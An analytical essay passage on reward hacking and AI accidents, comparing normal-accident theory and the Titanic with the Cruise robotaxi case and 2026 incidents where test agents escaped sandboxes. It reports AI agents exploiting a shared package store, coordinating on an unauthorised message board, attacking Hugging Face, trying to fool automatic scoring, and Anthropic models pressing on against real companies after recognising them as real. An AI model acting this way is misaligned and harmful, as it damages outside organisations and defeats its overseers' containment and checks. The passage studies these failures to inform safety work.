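A trained agent can find a way to get a result by trying one action after another, whereas a valve can stick but doesn't search for a way to let the water out. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes to increase that reward. If it can get more reward by doing something its designers never intended, training will tend to push it that way. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

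In a well-known example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners*. They rewarded it with the game's points, which came from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a place where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players usually did.

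Williams and Yampolskiy argue that an agent like this does not know it is breaking the rules and is "simply doing what was specified, and incredibly well". They add that an agent that is kept from reward hacking will always earn a lower reward. This is almost right. Let *A* be all the strategies open to the agent, *B* the smaller set its designers would accept, and *R*(*s*) the reward for strategy *s*. Then:

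maximum of *R*(*s*) in *B* ≤ maximum of *R*(*s*) in *A*

The two sides are equal if the best strategy overall is acceptable. Designers hope for this when they choose a reward, but they can't list everything in *A*.

An agent that searches can also reach failures that would rarely happen by chance. Suppose a safeguard stops all but one in a million possible sequences of actions. A machine that stumbles into one random sequence a day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to get past it. An agent that tries 1,000 random sequences a second in a simulation would take about 17 minutes, and less if it could learn from near successes. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a similar contrast in an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, who searched for disturbances that would make a trained agent fail and found failures that random disturbances would hardly ever have revealed.

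This danger resembles the unimagined scenario more than the normal accident, because the agent needs only one route that its designers didn't list. But guarding against a scenario once someone has thought of it works less well here than it would have on the *Titanic*, because a searching agent may find another route when designers block one. Icebergs don't adapt to a ship's design, so the builders could have protected the ship against a long scrape along the side if they had thought of it.

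Barkett and colleagues mention that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation combined several security flaws to get out of their test environment and into other organisations' systems.

Some writers think this way of talking is misleading. An article on AIhub argues that when a system seems to decide something, it is carrying out objectives and using permissions that people chose. If an agent deletes a company's live software, people trained it, put it to work and gave it permission to delete things. Blaming the agent's "autonomous behavior" hides those choices. Kroll and colleagues similarly reject the idea that AI is too new for ordinary safety engineering. They don't see surprising behaviour in a poorly understood system as evidence of a new kind of ability, since operating systems and databases have surprised their designers for decades.

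The AIhub article seems right about responsibility. But people can choose what a system is allowed to do without knowing everything it could do within those limits. For example, people wrote the rules of chess, but nobody knows the best way to play it. A company that grants an agent a dozen permissions is responsible for what follows, but it may not be able to predict how the agent will combine them.

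A better reason to doubt that AI is a special case is that Perrow's systems were already full of people looking for ways to reach their own goals. Shipowners used new safety equipment to sail faster, and factory workers disable sensors that slow them down. Security engineers also protect systems against burglars and hackers who look for routes that nobody listed. They try to give each person and program as little access as possible, so that anyone who finds a route they missed can reach less of the system. The same approach applies to AI agents, though a program can search much faster than a burglar and may already be inside the system it is bypassing.

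### The *Titanic* of AI

William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years, brought the *Titanic* into the debate about AI companies. In July he told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI's path was more like the Apollo programme or the *Titanic*. "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI," he said, "and so that's why I resigned."

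In *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, Tangermann reports the reasons Saunders gave for quitting. Saunders said that people may have called the *Titanic* unsinkable, but it didn't have enough lifeboats, and he accused OpenAI of putting newer, shinier products first. Windows Central quotes him as saying that OpenAI was on a path to change the world, but that its priorities when it released things were "more like a product company".

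Saunders believed a company knew of the danger of an AI disaster and gave it too little weight, which makes the disaster a discounted scenario rather than an unimagined one. The *Titanic*'s lifeboats are a good comparison, because officials had discussed the shortage for decades before the ship sank. The hull is a weaker comparison, since the ship could survive more flooding than its builders' own rule required.

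Apollo is a less reassuring model. Three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967. When Business Insider raised the programme's safety lapses, Saunders replied that no new technology could have zero risk. He wanted the company to take "all possible reasonable steps". He admired Apollo 13, which got its crew home in 1970 after an oxygen tank exploded. Maas lists the Apollo 13 accident among those to which people have applied Perrow's theory.

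After an explosion in their main spacecraft, the Apollo 13 astronauts survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat. It still worked because it had its own oxygen, batteries and engine. A lifeboat for an AI system would also have to keep working after the main system had failed. A second model that monitors the first would be a poor lifeboat if both shared the same weakness. Backups that an agent can't reach or delete would be better.

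Saunders's comparison is evidence of how one informed employee saw OpenAI, but we can't use it to judge how likely a disaster is. He described the company as he knew it up to early 2024, and someone who had stayed might have described it differently.

### Could safety work make the accident worse?

If an accident is bound to happen eventually, it may be better to have it early, while it is still small. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne use this idea in *AI Safety* to argue against safety work on AI. They don't mention Perrow, but their argument assumes the kind of inevitability he claimed.

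They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling in the end, so it would turn a few broken bones into a fatal fall. They think it would be wrong to give it to her. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
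2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at the first failure, the worse things are expected to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Conclusion: people should not provide the safety measures.

The argument resembles Petroski's story about a *Titanic* that never hits the iceberg, in which years of safe crossings encourage owners to build bigger ships with fewer lifeboats. It doesn't apply to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

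A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much depends on the first premise and on counting only the first failure. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, a failure in the second year 2 units, and so on, with the same chance of failure every year. The table gives the expected harm:

| Chance of failure each year | First failure, however long it takes | First failure, if the system runs for 20 years | All failures over 20 years |
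|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 6.4 | 21 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.7 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

If the system runs until it fails, greater safety increases the expected harm, as Cappelen and colleagues say. But if it runs for only 20 years, it may not fail, and a large improvement in safety greatly reduces the expected harm. Halving the chance of failure from 10 to 5 per cent barely reduces it, though, because the failures that still happen tend to come later and do more harm. If the system keeps running after each failure, the total harm over 20 years falls in proportion to the chance of failure.

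Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. The first, which they call optimism, denies that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt this for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if safety and danger grow at the same pace, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

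These are reasons to expect safety to be difficult, but they don't make failure certain. Keeping the yearly chance of failure low for a few decades may be enough if people then find a safer design or stop using the dangerous one.

The second kind of reply, holism, is that people should look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. They agree that saving the village is obviously right if the other attacks will happen anyway, even though it makes the first disaster bigger. But they point out that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, in which case an early, smaller disaster could save lives.

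Their argument therefore works best if people learn from small accidents and would not act without them. The record on this is mixed. The sinking of the *Titanic* led to new rules on lifeboats within two years. But the stuck valve at Davis-Besse didn't prevent Three Mile Island, and the cargo door that opened over Windsor didn't prevent the crash near Paris. In both cases, engineers understood the warning, but their companies failed to act on it in time. Deliberately leaving a system unsafe to get a useful warning would be a gamble that people would respond better than they did in those cases.

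Holists can also argue that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this argument requires great confidence in benefits nobody can yet predict.

The third reply is mitigation, which accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the harm, like a safety net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit the harm. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did. She might climb higher and still be safer, so a greater height would no longer mean a worse fall. Strict limits on what an AI agent can access could work the same way if people didn't relax them as the agent became more useful.

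## What do recent AI incidents show?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies were supposed to stay inside tests but broke into other organisations' computers. Less than three years earlier, a driverless taxi had dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. The same questions apply to each case: which accident the designers had prepared for, what happened instead, why, and what limited the harm.

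### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, but that a human driver would have done better. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position. It therefore drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

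The designers had prepared for collisions. It makes sense for a car to get out of the way after a minor one, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. The precaution did harm here because the software was wrong about what had happened, much like the operators at Three Mile Island.

Several errors combined within seconds, so the case partly resembles a normal accident. But a designer could have found the danger by asking where a pedestrian might be after a collision. Since the nineteenth century, trams have been fitted with guards to keep people from going under the wheels. The case looks more like a scenario the designers left out than an interaction nobody could have foreseen.

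It is harder to say whether Cruise failed to think of the scenario or thought of it and left it out. Koopman (2024) bases his analysis on the investigation Cruise commissioned. He notes that the investigation's main part, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, is largely about who knew what and who told whom. The technical part, by Exponent, is redacted. The software engineer Dan Luu adds in his notes on the investigation that Cruise's safety processes were outside Quinn Emanuel's mandate. Evidence that Cruise had considered the scenario and discounted it would be in those processes.

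The car reportedly stopped after 20 feet only because it detected a fault in one of its wheels. If so, luck limited the harm.

The regulators complained mainly about what Cruise did after the accident. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason, according to Cruise, was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. According to Luu's notes, the company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew about it by then, and Cruise had planned to disclose it by playing a video. The failure to disclose was a serious management failure, but it couldn't have caused the accident because it happened afterwards.

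In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to collisions. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal fine, both for reports that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The new software made this accident less likely to happen again, but Cruise couldn't tell from it whether the cars' software had other omissions like the one it fixed.

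### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. To keep the agents from doing harm, it relied on isolating each one in a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment. Between 11 and 13 July, agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

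OpenAI described the design in a technical report that August. The controls were supposed to stop agents from making unauthorised connections or visiting prohibited sites, so the company had imagined an agent trying to get out. Because the agents also needed to install software, OpenAI gave them an internal store of packages, partly so they wouldn't have to contact the public internet directly.

This precaution became the agents' main way out. Because many agents used the same store, they could also leave one another messages there. The store resembles the zirconium sheets that builders added to the Fermi reactor for safety, except that the agents were actively looking for something to exploit.

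OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

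Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task nobody had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says it was solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks it was mainly information about how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They spent much of their effort trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on.

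OpenAI blamed the agents' behaviour on a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. METR's findings support the idea that interaction between the agents mattered. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. Together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time.

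"Unexpected" is harder to accept. OpenAI's own review found that cheating and probing had increased during the training runs behind the main model involved, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them. The company had also had several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and unauthorised internet access | Agents went on using the board in June |
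| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The software store crashed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | Rebuilt it, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
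| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the test | Stopped the test, and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI did not understand what had happened until nine days after the break-in began, about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Similarly, technicians found the water under the Indian Point reactor when a different fault sent them into the building. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

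The attack was fast, but the system around it had too much slack to be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Staff had two weeks between the June alert and the break-in and could have stopped the test at any time, but nobody did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face limited the harm by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Chance may also have helped, because a large share of the agents, including all the main attack coordinators that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

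### Was it just bad security?

Many security specialists would say that the attack can be explained without a special theory. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

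Several facts support this view. Many workloads shared one set of credentials, which is poor practice even when only people use them. A supporting service gave the agents a path around the network controls. Some Hugging Face users had left their own credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI wrote that such attacks don't change the basic rules of security, like giving each program as little access as possible and keeping systems separate.

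The decisions about stopping the test matter even more. If OpenAI had ended it on 27 June and kept it closed until someone understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened. So by the standard Hopkins applied to Three Mile Island, the accident was not inevitable, however strangely the agents behaved.

Hindsight makes the June alert look clearer than it was. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and a company that stopped work for every alert would get little done. But these points don't excuse the response on 5 July, when responders already had evidence that someone had taken control of the software store. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the messages between agents at that time. This fits the pattern Turner described, because other people in the company had seen a message board weeks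 earlier.

The security explanation accounts less well for why the repairs failed. On 6 July OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and within two days agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. The agents had kept searching for routes, as human hackers do, but OpenAI had not treated its own test agents as that kind of threat.

Bad security best explains why the attack was possible and lasted so long, while the interaction between agents explains its scale and form. OpenAI missed the possibility that agents in separate sandboxes would work together, and it had less excuse for this after May.

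### Test environments with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The model was told it had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open.

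- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
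- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had prepared for models that attacked fictional targets inside a sealed environment. Safety depended on that seal, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, knew that the environment was open to the outside. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. The failure was mostly neglect. It wasn't an epistemic accident, because checking the connection beforehand would have been easy.

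The unreachable target still interacted with the statement that there was no internet. When a model couldn't reach its fictional target, it looked elsewhere, and the statement made real systems easier to mistake for part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", which is still correct if someone leaves the connection open.

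The incidents were hard to find because they were rare. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A person who checked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

In one case, the software library's own security system limited the harm by removing the malicious package after about an hour. In another, the research model stopped by itself. But two of the first three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

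### Did the cases have a common cause?

Irregular built all four of Anthropic's tests. Press reports in August and September 2026 also linked the firm to similar incidents at Meta and Google, in which models reached real companies through misconfigured tests. If the reports are right, all three companies relied on the same contractor to keep their models contained, much as two pumps may depend on the same power supply.

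Anthropic's later search gives this explanation some support. It covered about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other cases as serious as these four. But the pattern would be weaker evidence if Irregular ran most of the tests of this kind. Judging the contractor would require knowing how many tests it ran for each company and how many tests other firms ran without an incident.

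Not all of these incidents can be blamed on a contractor. The attack on Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own environment. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it access, so a misconfigured connection was not to blame.

Broken tasks may be a more general cause. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and in at least two of Anthropic's cases the models had trouble reaching the target they were supposed to attack. Persistence is useful when a task can be solved, but an agent that persists at an impossible task has nothing left to try except things its designers didn't intend. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable before running it.

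Training that rewards cheating may make this worse. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, though it doesn't show how much such training contributed to the real incidents.

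### How the labels changed

Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. A *harness* is the software that runs a model in a test. At the time, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated.

In September Anthropic withdrew that strong claim, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now also found that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and added clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

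The research model stopped the attack, but that also looks less reassuring because it usually continued when the researchers reran parts of that incident.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that labels this one differently. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the incident to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. An AI system wrote the entry, which the OECD says doesn't represent its official views. People who count incidents from such a database could still classify this one as a faulty setup and miss what Anthropic later found about the models.

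The evidence for each label also varies between the cases:

| | Interaction | Omitted scenario | Discounted risk or neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Three errors led to a harmful attempt to pull over | A person trapped under the car | Unclear, because the investigation did not examine Cruise's safety processes |
| Hugging Face | Agents pooled what they learned | Separate agents working together | Strong evidence, from late May onwards |
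| Anthropic's tests | An open connection, a false instruction and targets the models couldn't reach | A model mistaking real systems for fictional ones | Strong evidence, because nobody checked the connection |

None of the three is a clear example of a normal accident. Each involved failures that combined in unexpected ways, but in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents people had plenty of time to step in, and a fairly simple precaution would probably have prevented the harm. The Cruise accident was tightly coupled, but a rule against moving after hitting a person would have covered it.

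### Who did the investigating?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies involved. Cruise paid for the investigation of its accident, and Anthropic has so far investigated itself. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but no other payment, and the two agreed beforehand on the questions METR would answer. But OpenAI set the dates METR would cover and could remove non-public information from METR's findings.

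Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner, Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the first warnings, in May, and METR agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. METR could therefore say a great deal about how the agents had interacted but very little about neglect. Its researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

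Three cases are too few to show which kind of AI accident is most common, and these three are well known because they did harm or because a company looked for them. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

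Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to employees and to records from outside the period when they happened. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that it covered the company's use of AI in research and was separate from the investigation of the break-ins.
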